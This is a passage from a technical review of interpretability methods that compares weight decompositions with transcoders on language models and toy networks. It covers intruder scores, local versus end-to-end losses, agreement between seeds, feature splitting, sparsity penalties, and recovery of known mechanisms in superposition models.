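The table gives two numbers for each matrix. The first is the intruder score, for which chance is 0.20. The second is the overlap between two subcomponents, calculated as the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which either is active. A high overlap means many subcomponents do the same thing.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
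| Activation-supported | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.03 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| Adversarial with local loss | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Adversarial with local loss, without ablation losses | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 0.16 |

On Gemma, the adversarial method's subcomponents were no more recognisable than chance and overlapped heavily, whereas the activation-supported ones scored 0.62 and barely overlapped. The transcoder also used a local loss but reached only 0.29 on the same matrix, so local comparison alone does not explain the result. The requirement to rebuild the residual stream probably contributed a lot.

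That requirement also makes the intruder scores hard to compare. In the activation-supported method, a subcomponent counts as active exactly when its paired latent in the residual-stream autoencoder is active. The judge sees texts selected by that latent, so the score measures how readable the autoencoder is. The score would be the same even if the subcomponent wrote something unrelated.

Cao and colleagues ran two tests with a separately trained autoencoder at the matrix's output. In the first, a judge compared texts on which a subcomponent was active with texts for the output latent it affected most, on a scale from 1 to 3. The activation-supported pairs scored 1.02 points higher than random pairs on GPT-2, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen. For the adversarial pairs, the differences were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. In the second test, they subtracted subcomponents from the weights to change a chosen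 output latent. On Qwen, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that latent as when they removed random subcomponents, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. These results are better evidence that the subcomponents themselves are meaningful, although only about 5% of the total change in the output latents fell on the chosen one.

### What adding and removing losses did

Adding the local loss to the adversarial method raised its intruder score slightly on all three models. It also reduced the overlap on Gemma from 0.44 to 0.14, but increased it on Qwen from 0.18 to 0.24. When subcomponents were counted as active only if their causal importance was above 0.1, the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues favour, the local loss raised the score more clearly on Gemma (from 0.22 to 0.38) and Qwen (from 0.26 to 0.34), but lowered it on GPT-2 (from 0.53 to 0.41).

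These runs don't isolate the effect of comparing locally, because two other things changed with it. The local loss uses the causal importances themselves as masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues had deliberately avoided in training. Cao and colleagues also added an automatic sparsity control to the versions with a local loss, but not to the original adversarial method. When they tested this control separately, it did not improve the intruder score on GPT-2 or Qwen. On GPT-2, however, it reduced the concentration of the adversarial method's edits from 0.9 to 0.2 times that of random edits. Adding the local loss as well gave 0.3, so the apparent harm from the local loss probably came from the control.

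To isolate the effect of the local loss, a tester would change only where training measures the error, while keeping the random and adversarial masks and the sparsity control the same.

Removing the ablation losses (the KL divergence under random and adversarial masks) from the version with a local loss lowered the intruder score from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 but raised it by 0.05 on Gemma and 0.03 on Qwen. It also made edits aimed at a single latent less precise on all three models. On Qwen, the concentration of these edits relative to random edits fell from 1.1 to 0.4.

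Adding a random ablation loss to the transcoder did more damage, lowering its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. However, this result is weak evidence about ablation losses in weight decompositions. Switching on all the parts of a weight decomposition restores W, but a transcoder has no equivalent setting, so switching on random inactive parts would probably spoil its output.

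Cao and colleagues omitted the ablation losses and the requirement that the parts add up to W. They think the ablation losses may still be valuable, because these losses push a decomposition towards parts that people can edit independently, but they leave adapting them to their method for future work.

### How far the experiment supports local comparison

Cao and colleagues invented the method that won the comparison, and they also trained the adversarial method that lost. They used the published learning rate and importance predictor design for the adversarial method, but gave it the same loss weights on all three models. Their sparsity penalty weight was 0.00001, a twentieth of the 0.0002 that Bushnaq and colleagues used on the 67-million-parameter model. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so this ratio doesn't prove that the penalty was too weak. But Cao and colleagues observed that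 the adversarial runs often produced subcomponents that were active on too many tokens. Tuning each matrix separately might have helped, although controlling sparsity automatically did not.

The adversarial method's extra losses are also designed mainly to improve mechanistic faithfulness, not readability. Cao and colleagues do not report the KL divergence, the rise in loss or the effect of a worst-case search for any method in their main experiments. The adversarial decompositions may therefore have reproduced the models' predictions well with unreadable parts, or the activation-supported ones may have reproduced them badly with readable parts. The example with true output (10, 1) shows that even a small local error could accompany a large loss of performance.

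On the Qwen matrix, the activation-supported method had another advantage. Its encoder selects subcomponents by reading the residual stream after the attention layer, which already includes the output that those subcomponents have to reproduce. Cao and colleagues chose this point because attention gathers information from other positions, and the earlier residual stream would not contain that information.

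With one matrix per model, matrix type, depth and model size all vary together. The comparison between GPT-2 and Gemma fits poorly with the idea that distance from the output is the problem. Layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 11 layers after it and layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B has 12, so the training signal passes through a similar number of layers, yet the adversarial method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Gemma. Decomposing the same type of matrix at several depths in one model would separate the effect of distance from those of matrix type and model size.

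The experiment also can't show how errors in different matrices combine. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small for their case studies, so the method can run on a whole model. But small squared errors in the individual matrices can still add up to a large change in the predictions, as happened with the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained one at a time.

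### Hidden activations in the 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition on final predictions alone, so its local error measures how far the hidden activations drift when training doesn't directly constrain them. Under random masks, the mean squared error was 0.41. In another decomposition, trained with an added penalty on this error, it was 0.33. They describe the two as similar.

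The small improvement suggests that the decomposition didn't rely heavily on a different route, at least under random masks. If it had, its errors would probably have been much larger than those of a decomposition trained to avoid them, as they were for the end-to-end autoencoders in GPT-2. But about 80% of the error remained even with the penalty, and superposition noise is one possible reason. If thousands of unneeded subcomponents each write a little to the activations, removing a random part of each will always change those activations, and training can't prevent this without making more subcomponents important.

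With the causal importances as masks, the error was 0.85, about twice as high as with random masks. Noise would also be expected to produce this increase, because the causal importance masks remove the unneeded subcomponents completely, while random masks leave them at about half strength. But the loss is also higher than with random masks, so some of the additional error affects the predictions.

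Whether these errors are large or small depends on how much the activations vary. An error of 0.41 would be serious if the variance were 0.5 and minor if it were 50. Dividing the error by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained, which Cao and colleagues used in training. To test whether the remaining error is noise, one could add it to the target model's activations one layer at a time and measure the KL divergence at the final output.

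### Agreement between random seeds

If local and end-to-end training find different parts, it helps to know which parts are really in the network. One common check is to repeat the training with another random seed, which changes the starting values, and see whether the same parts appear. Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another run, and averaged the similarities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

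| Parts | Where training compares | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latents | Layer output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Layer outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents | Final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Final predictions | 0.35 |
| Subcomponents, direction read | Final predictions | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, direction written | Final predictions | 0.48 |
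| Subcomponents, whole matrix | Final predictions | 0.28 |
| Untrained subcomponents, either direction | – | 0.13 |
| Untrained subcomponents, whole matrix | – | 0.01 |

The figure of 0.28 for whole matrices exaggerates the disagreement, because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their reading directions multiplied by that of their writing directions. Multiplying 0.52 by 0.48 gives 0.25, so the whole matrices agree about as well as their directions suggest. Grouping the subcomponents into components raised the agreement only to 0.32.

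Per-layer transcoders drop from 0.81 to 0.44 when they are trained on the final predictions instead of the layer's output, which suggests that the training criterion matters more here than the type of component. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern with autoencoders in GPT-2 small. The latents changed considerably from seed to seed when the autoencoders were trained on predictions alone, but not when they were trained locally or when errors at later layers were added to the loss. Evidently, many solutions can match the final predictions, and comparing activations at intermediate layers rules out some of them.

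Agreement between runs is weak evidence on its own that the parts are real. The singular value decomposition gives the same terms every time, apart from tied singular values and sign flips, so it would score 1 even though it ignores the network's inputs. Local training also uses nearly the same activations in every run, so it will keep finding the strongest patterns in them whether or not the network uses those patterns, as it did with the direction before layer 10 of GPT-2. Near-duplicate latents can raise the score further, because each one has more possible close matches in the other run.

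Low agreement between runs also does not show that the parts are wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that neural networks can often implement the same behaviour in many ways, and suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If they are right, a researcher can claim less from a single run. A statement such as "this model has one subcomponent for opening brackets" might hold for one seed and not for the next. A researcher could instead check whether removing the closest-matching subcomponents in two runs changes the same predictions, which might hold even if their directions differ.

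*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that allows a more direct check, because every MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a known, fixed set of 8,192. The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents to reconstruct these outputs, so an exact solution was available. Across several sparsity levels and training variants, the latents matched the true vectors with an average similarity of only 0.37 to 0.47. Transcoders, which must produce the output from the layer's input, did better on every measure. Reproducing what a layer does with its input is evidently a stronger constraint than reproducing its outputs alone. Cao and colleagues' local loss is closer to the transcoder's task, which counts in its favour, but this experiment did not include weight decompositions.

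### Choosing a criterion

Testing a claim that selected parts account for a model's behaviour requires an end-to-end score, because local errors don't measure how much the predictions change. Local errors are more useful for finding faults. If the predictions are wrong, the errors at successive layers show where the substituted model starts to diverge from the target. If the predictions are right, large errors at later layers suggest that the substituted model may compute them differently from the target. Dividing by the variance makes these errors comparable between layers.

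For training on deep models, Karvonen's results favour starting with a local loss and adding the KL divergence towards the end. The relative weight of the two needs care because he found that their sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. He therefore rescaled the KL term on every batch to match the squared error. It is unknown whether this recipe works for weight decompositions, and it would not replace training under random and adversarial masks. A very sparse decomposition may need the end-to-end loss from the start.

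*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) combines both criteria with a further test called a bridging loss. This test runs the substituted model's activations after a given layer through the target model's remaining layers and measures the KL divergence of the predictions. It also runs the target's activations through the substituted model's remaining layers, and repeats both tests at every layer.

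For weight decompositions, this would address the main weakness of each criterion. In the earlier network of two multiplications, switching models between the two multiplications would expose the pair of weights that compensate for each other. In the example at the start of this section, the original later layers would produce the correct prediction from (0, 1), despite its squared error of 100, but not from (10, 0).

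## What is given up for sparsity, readability and a closer match

A tester can improve almost any fidelity score by keeping more subcomponents. With every subcomponent at full strength, the substituted version of the 67-million-parameter model almost matches the target model's loss, but this selection explains nothing because it keeps everything. Keeping only the important subcomponents, about 205 per position, raises the loss by 0.23 nats. A fidelity score therefore means little without the number of subcomponents kept (L0).

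### The trade-off curve

Plotting the rise in loss against L0 gives a curve that falls as L0 grows. One method beats another if its curve is lower at every L0. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many parts the user will accept. Bushnaq and colleagues use Occam's razor to choose between two decompositions that capture the same share of a network's performance. They prefer the one with fewer parts, provided that the parts contain similar amounts of computational machinery.

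L0 also needs a baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the rank of the original matrices, which is usually 768 for the MLP matrices in this model. The decomposition uses on average about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix at each position, or roughly 1% of that rank. This varies widely by layer, from about 3 per matrix in layer 1 to about 15 in layer 3.

If a network used exactly 200 rank-one mechanisms at each position and the others had no effect, the curve would have a sharp corner at 200, because keeping fewer would do obvious damage and keeping more would not help. In their paper on the stochastic method, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that in this ideal case, with exact arithmetic and no sampling noise, any positive penalty on importance would make the right decomposition the best one. In real networks, many parts have slight effects, so the curve bends gradually and no single L0 is correct.

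For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues propose training the predictor to give each subcomponent a cut-off point on the curve instead of a fixed importance. A user could then take a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one from the same decomposition.

### How the importance penalty sets the balance

The importance penalty is the sum of |g|^p over all subcomponents, averaged over token positions and multiplied by a coefficient. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, which raises the penalty on small importance values relative to large ones.

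| Causal importance g | Penalty at p = 2 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.16 |

Early in training, a subcomponent's small importance is barely penalized. By the end, the penalty on an importance of 0.01 is 16% of the penalty on an importance of 1, so training pushes small values to exactly zero. L0 therefore starts high and falls throughout the run, and an early value is a poor guide to the final one.

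In the language model, the coefficient is 0.0002, and a related penalty applies to subcomponents that are important too often. For a subcomponent that is important at one position in a hundred, the two penalties together add about 0.001 to the training loss at each position where it is important. Keeping the subcomponent there is worthwhile only if it reduces the mismatch in predictions by more than that. Doubling both coefficients would double the required reduction, so fewer subcomponents would be kept and the match would get worse. At the end of training, the two penalties contributed 0.22 to the loss, while the mismatch under random and adversarial masks contributed 0.41.

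In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a toy network with one MLP layer of 50 neurons that computes a simple function of each of 100 input features. With a suitable coefficient, they found one subcomponent of the first MLP matrix for each feature. When the coefficient was too low, a single feature made many subcomponents important. When it was too high, the importance values shrank far below 1 and the reconstruction became poor. The second MLP matrix, which should act as one block of 50 subcomponents, also split into about 100 narrower ones.

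Negative masks contributed to this splitting along with the high penalty. The 2025 method let masks go slightly below zero, which made training unstable, and Bushnaq and colleagues later found that the splitting largely disappeared when they prevented this. In language models, they report that the decomposition collapses and reconstructs badly if the penalty coefficient is too high, and that too many subcomponents are important at once if it is too low. If few or no importance values reach 1 on most inputs, the coefficient may be too high.

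### Three ways to count active parts

Comparing L0 between methods is harder because their parts differ in size and reach. An MLP layer uses subcomponents from two matrices but latents from a single per-layer transcoder, and a cross-layer latent can count towards several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use three counts:

- Active parts per module: the number of active subcomponents per matrix, or of active latents per transcoder.
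- Active parts per MLP reconstruction: the number of parts that contribute to the output of one MLP layer.
- Total active parameters: the number of weights in all the active parts.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose three methods raise the loss by the same amount: a weight decomposition with 10 active subcomponents per matrix, a per-layer transcoder with 16 active latents, and a cross-layer transcoder with 8 active latents at each layer, which write to their own layer and all later ones. In the 67-million-parameter model, each MLP subcomponent has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 parameters. A per-layer latent has 1,536, with 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A cross-layer latent has 2,688 on average, with more in earlier layers because latents there write to more layers.

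| Count, averaged over the four layers | Weight decomposition | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Active parts per MLP reconstruction | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Active parameters per layer | 76,800 | 24,576 | 21,504 |

The weight decomposition looks sparser than the per-layer transcoder in the first row but less sparse in the other two, and its count in the last row is three times as large. Which count is most useful depends on the purpose. Someone labeling parts by hand cares about the number of parts, while someone tracing the arithmetic cares more about how many numbers the parts contain.

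None of the counts includes the computation needed to choose the active parts. The parameter count does include a transcoder latent's reading vector, which largely determines whether the latent is active. It excludes the much larger importance predictor that the weight decomposition relies on to choose its active parts.

### The comparison with transcoders

For their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder with the usual local loss. Each transcoder had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active at a time. This average, called L0, was set before training using BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch. They then replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. The weight decomposition didn't need a separate training run for each L0, because changing the importance threshold gives different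 points on its curve of loss against L0.

The weight decomposition raised loss less for a given number of active parts or parameters, under all three counts. The result for parameters is the most striking, since a subcomponent has two and a half times as many as a per-layer latent. But this advantage disappeared once the training objectives matched, so the comparison doesn't show that decomposing weights in itself gives a better trade-off.

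### Intruder scores

Training transcoders on the final predictions gave a closer match but made their latents harder to read. Bushnaq and colleagues measured readability with the intruder test. They chose intruder texts with a similar density of activations so that the judge could not pick out the intruder by its number of active tokens.

The subcomponents' scores improved greatly when only importances above 0.1 counted as active. At that threshold, the subcomponents were about as readable as the latents of locally trained transcoders, and more readable than those of transcoders trained on final predictions.

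The threshold has almost no effect on the loss, and it makes the comparison with transcoders fairer because BatchTopK already discards weak activations. But the higher score reflects only a subcomponent's stronger uses. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0.8 on opening brackets and 0.05 on many other kinds of token, the thresholded test measures only how recognisable the brackets are.

The subcomponents were also trained on final predictions, so that criterion alone does not explain why the transcoders trained on them scored low. Requiring the subcomponents to add up to the original weights and to be removable in any combination may rule out some unreadable solutions. If so, the effect isn't reliable, because Cao and colleagues applied the same method to matrices from two larger models and got scores close to chance.

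### Whether readability is evidence of faithfulness

An intruder score depends only on where a subcomponent is active, so it reflects the importance predictor more than the weights. The predictor's attention runs in both directions, so the importance it assigns at one token can depend on later tokens, which the target model cannot see at that point. The predictor uses later tokens because they can determine what matters earlier. For example, whether the model needs the information it stores at a person's name depends on whether a later prediction uses it. But a predictor with access to the whole text can also sort tokens into tidy categories that the subcomponent's own input does not distinguish.

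A readable part can be entirely unfaithful. If one of the expert networks in Braun and colleagues' spurious decomposition is active only on French text and another only on computer code, a judge would easily recognise both, though neither is related to the target's weights.

A faithful part can also be unreadable. In the toy network with 100 features, the second MLP matrix acts as a single block, and its 50 subcomponents are important together on almost every input. Bushnaq and colleagues found that individual subcomponents looked noisy even though the decomposition was right, because the subcomponents can be rotated among themselves without changing their sum. The largest query subcomponent in layer 1 of the language model is also hard to read, because it is important on almost every token and the texts that activate it have little in common.

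Some roles are simple but hard to see in short extracts. Two other query subcomponents in layer 1 are important mostly just after the first token of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the subcomponents from extracts of up to 41 tokens, and the labels seem to miss this pattern. A judge looking for a shared topic or type of word could easily miss it too.

Readability is better evidence when it comes with a good result under strict ablation. If removing a subcomponent leaves the predictions unchanged wherever its importance is zero and changes them elsewhere, a researcher can use a recognisable pattern in its importance values to learn when the network needs that piece of its weights. Without the ablation result, the pattern may only reflect recognisable categories in the text, which a sparse method could find using little information from the network.

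### Feature splitting

Readability can also improve through feature splitting. As a transcoder's dictionary grows, several narrower latents can replace one broad latent, such as separate latents for brackets in chemistry, in code and in citations. The narrower latents may be easy to label and give a better match at the same L0, but they can make one mechanism look like several. In the extreme case, every training input could have its own latent.

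Requiring that unimportant parts be removable in any combination should prevent this in a weight decomposition. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input unchanged, so its matrix is the identity. A faithful decomposition needs two subcomponents, and both are important on almost every input. A cheating decomposition could have eight subcomponents, each reading and writing along one of eight directions spaced evenly around a half-circle. If every input lies along one of these directions, a single subcomponent gives the correct output, and L0 falls from 2 to 1.

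But the eight matrices sum to four times the identity, so the remainder must be minus three times the identity. If a tester removes the remainder and sets the seven supposedly unimportant subcomponents to half strength, the output is 2.5 times as large as it should be. Random masks would expose this immediately. A transcoder has no equivalent check, because its training never switches on latents that its encoder leaves inactive.

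Bushnaq and colleagues tested this case in 2025 by inserting an identity matrix into a toy network. For a two-by-two identity matrix, they found only two subcomponents of non-negligible size, although the method allowed for more.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the language model decomposition with half, twice and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. In all four runs, including the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens, so the extra capacity went unused. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents that were alive grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, from 4,000 to 32,000.

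The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is puzzling because the earlier count was 9,972 living subcomponents, each with a mean importance above one in a million. Importance never exceeds 1, so each of these must have some importance on at least one token in a million. The capacity test probably used a higher threshold for activity or covered fewer matrices. Either would be acceptable if all four runs used the same rule.

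A larger dictionary might have more living latents either because it splits features or because it finds rare ones that the smaller dictionary missed. To distinguish these cases, Bushnaq and colleagues matched parts between sizes by the direction they write, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of these directions was above 0.5.

| Smaller decomposition | Larger decomposition | Parts in the smaller one with several matches in the larger |
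|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, 4,000 latents | Per-layer transcoders, 32,000 latents | 57.0% |
| Weight decomposition, half capacity | Weight decomposition, four times capacity | 2.7% |

Both comparisons involve an eightfold increase in capacity, but the gap exaggerates the difference in splitting because a part with no match counts the same as a part with exactly one. Subcomponents from different runs often fail to match even when the runs are the same size. The latents of locally trained per-layer transcoders agree much more closely between runs, so they had far more opportunities for multiple matches. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the pattern held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which helps, but it would help more to know what share of the parts with at least one match had several.

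Matching by writing direction also can't distinguish a split latent from two real mechanisms that produce the same output in different situations. The flat number of living subcomponents is therefore stronger evidence against splitting than the 2.7% figure. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

### Two jobs in one subcomponent

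The opposite error is to merge separate mechanisms. If two rank-one matrices write the same direction u but read different directions v and w, their sum is u(v + w)ᵀ, which also has rank one, so one subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive along the direction it read and another when the input was strongly negative.

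One theoretical construction fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits in each group of eight share the same source or target neurons, so each group sums to a single rank-one matrix. Such merging could therefore replace the 64 circuits with eight subcomponents.

The importance penalty gives no reason to separate the jobs, because it adds up to the same total if they never occur together and a larger one if they do. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a frequency penalty, which makes one subcomponent that is important half the time cost more than two that are each important a quarter of the time. For a subcomponent with importance 1 at s positions in a batch and 0 elsewhere, the frequency penalty is proportional to

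s log₂(1 + s)

The next table gives the penalties for two jobs that each occur at 1,000 positions. The total includes the frequency penalty at half weight, as in the language model's decomposition.

| When the jobs occur | Subcomponents | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At different positions | One for both jobs | 2,000 | 21,900 | 13,000 |
| At different positions | One for each job | 2,000 | 19,900 | 12,000 |
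| At the same positions | One for both jobs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| At the same positions | One for each job | 2,000 | 19,900 | 12,000 |

Separate subcomponents lower the total by about 8% if the jobs never coincide, but double it if they always do. In this example, separating the jobs stops being worthwhile when they coincide at more than about 140 of the 1,000 positions.

The same penalty also encourages feature splitting. Two copies of one mechanism, each important in half of its contexts, would get the same 8% reduction. The strict test should prevent this, because each copy would disturb the output whenever a mask left it on in the other's contexts. A decomposition with a frequency penalty therefore depends heavily on its ablation losses, and this decomposition fails under long searches for bad masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that setting the frequency penalty too low, on the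 other hand, tends to give fewer subcomponents with too many roles each.

### Description length and simplicity

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mainly because it worked, but they also justify it by description length, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes a small error wherever the subcomponent is important. These errors add up, so a subcomponent that is important more often needs more bits per number to keep the total error below a fixed limit. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of s. If the damage at each position grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent that is important four times as often needs one more bit per number. The argument assumes that errors of a given size do equal damage in every subcomponent and none where the importance is zero.

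Their algorithm for grouping subcomponents into components also minimises a description length:

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is its total rank. The logarithm is the cost of naming one group out of k, and α sets the cost of describing the matrices in it. Merging two subcomponents saves naming both when they are important together, but it adds the cost of describing both when only one is needed. For two that are important equally often, merging shortens the description if

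α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where q is the probability that one is important when the other is. With 9,972 groups and α at 6.6, the algorithm would merge pairs that coincide at least half the time. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. The algorithm also considers only importance at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose query and key parts work at different positions.

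Both formulas measure the length of a description of the weights in use, but an explanation has to describe what the network computes with those weights, and the two descriptions can differ greatly. For example, a 768-by-768 identity matrix just copies its input, but it has rank 768, so it needs at least 768 subcomponents, nearly all of them important at every position. It is therefore extremely complex by any of the counts above.

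A small number of weights can also take part in a complicated computation. Suppose one subcomponent of the first MLP matrix writes to a single neuron and another writes to all 3,072. Each has rank one and counts as one active part. But explaining the second may require following its effect through 3,072 nonlinear functions, and the effect at each neuron depends on what other subcomponents write there. Bushnaq and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that these interactions are simpler than in the worst case, but they consider the analysis far from definitive. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they use rank and frequency as substitutes.

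## Checking against known mechanisms and by editing the weights

Failing a reasonable substitution test counts against a decomposition, but a decomposition can pass and still be incomplete. Suppose a network stores the same association in two attention layers, and either copy is enough to produce the right answer. A decomposition can give the copy in the first layer a causal importance of 1 and the copy in the second an importance of 0. It then passes even the strict removal test, because every selection keeps the first copy. But if someone deletes that copy to erase the association, the network still gives the right answer. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) points out that no current parameter decomposition method has dealt with this problem.

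Two other checks can provide evidence that substitution can't. Researchers can decompose a small network whose mechanisms they already know and compare the resulting subcomponents with those mechanisms. They can also predict how editing a subcomponent will change the network's behaviour, then make the edit and test the prediction. Substitution only weakens subcomponents, but an edit can also reverse a subcomponent's sign or give it a new output, and the decomposition's training never covers these changes.

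### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test network is the toy model of superposition, which computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the smallest version, x has five features, each between 0 and 1, and most are zero at any time. W compresses them into two numbers, and Wᵀ expands these back to five. Training makes the output as close to x as possible. A larger version compresses 40 features into 10 numbers.

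The right answer for the small version is five rank-one matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If only the third feature is present, only the third column matters, because the other columns add only slight interference, which the ReLU removes. The singular value decomposition can't find this answer because it gives at most two terms for the small W, which has rank 2.

Both 2025 papers score how well a method recovers the columns of W. The direction score is an average of best-match cosine similarities, like the measure of agreement between seeds. The length score is the recovered column's length divided by the true column's length. A perfect score is 1 on both.

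| Toy model | Attribution-based method, direction / length | Stochastic method, direction / length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 / 0.893 | 1.000 / 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 / 0.935 | 1.000 / 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | failed | 1.000 / 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | failed | 1.000 / 1.031 |

The attribution-based method found the right directions, but its parts were 7% to 11% too short. The method penalises the size of the weights in each part to keep the parts simple, so shrinking a part lowers the penalty. The stochastic method penalises only the causal importances, which leaves the weights at their full size. Braun and colleagues also found the attribution-based method very brittle on the five-feature network, where it needed an adjustment that didn't help on other networks.

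The last two rows are for the networks from the earlier feature-splitting test, which have an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. Here the decomposition has to find both parts that are important on almost every input and parts that are rarely important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several reasons why the older method is fragile: the researcher has to guess how many parts the network uses on a typical input, training adjusts only the parts selected on each input, and gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a part.

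### More functions than neurons

A harder test uses the toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons from the previous section, whose task Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. Most inputs are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix writes each input into a residual stream of width 1,000 along its own direction, and the transpose of that matrix reads out the results. The residual stream already carries xᵢ forward, so the 50 neurons have to compute all 100 ReLU functions.

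A simple solution would assign one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other functions. The trained network had a lower error than this solution would, and seemed to spread each function over several neurons. The expected answer was therefore one component for each function, connected to many neurons. To check this, the researchers calculated each neuron's contribution to each function i by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads input i by how strongly it writes to output i.

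Braun and colleagues gave the attribution-based method 130 components for the 100 functions, since some components die during training. It found a component for each function, with contributions similar to the target model's but somewhat too small. In many trials, they then removed a random half of the components. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those as well.

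This test is closer to the strict criterion than removing all the unimportant parts together, and it exposed a flaw: some components also partly computed a second function. Removing them caused large errors when that function's input was active, so the errors formed two clusters instead of one.

The stochastic method matched the contributions more closely. It also did better when the researchers spread the neurons over several layers, so that each correct component spans all the layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, Braun and colleagues' attribution-based method found such components, but more of them mixed two functions. With 17 neurons in each of three layers and 102 functions, it struggled, while the stochastic method found a subcomponent for each function in every layer's input matrix. The stochastic method's results still varied with the random seed in these deeper networks.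 In the two-layer network, its contributions were also slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

### A disputed answer

The researchers trained these networks instead of writing the weights by hand, so the "known" mechanisms are partly inferred. For the MLP's output matrix in the compressed-computation network, the attribution-based method found 100 parts, about one per function, and Braun and colleagues accepted this. The stochastic method found the single block of 50 subcomponents already described. Bushnaq and colleagues, who had been unsure which to expect, concluded that the block was correct and that the earlier result came from a poor choice of the number of active components. They may be right, but the stochastic method's match with this answer isn't evidence that the method works, because its output helped them decide which answer was correct.

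In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt about whether this network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The random input directions aren't exactly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so the residual stream returns each input mixed with small amounts of the others. The MLP can lower the error by cancelling some of this mixture, without computing additional ReLU functions.

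The network's advantage over the simple solution grew with the size of the mixing term, up to a limit, and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed the term. They also built a solution from the mixing term alone. It beat the simple solution and had a pattern of losses similar to the trained network's. But its weights looked different and it didn't fully match the trained network's loss, which is why their title includes the word "probably". Braun and colleagues had suspected that their network might differ from true computation in superposition, so they chose a separate name.

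The objection doesn't make the decomposition wrong, since its subcomponents still match what the weights do with each input. But the result is only weak evidence that the method can separate functions that interfere with one another. The 100 input directions are linearly independent, so the input matrix can be split exactly, on all the inputs that occur, into one rank-one part per input, and each part outputs zero when its input is absent. Removing the parts for absent inputs therefore changes nothing, whatever the neurons compute.

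Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, offer a replacement. They trained a version of the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors on a few functions more heavily. For example, a solution with no error on 50 functions and an error of 0.5 on the other 50 has a slightly lower total squared error than one with an error of 0.36 on all 100, but nearly twice the total fourth-power error.

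| Solution | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Half the functions perfect, half with error 0.5 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| All functions with error 0.36 | 13.0 | 1.7 |

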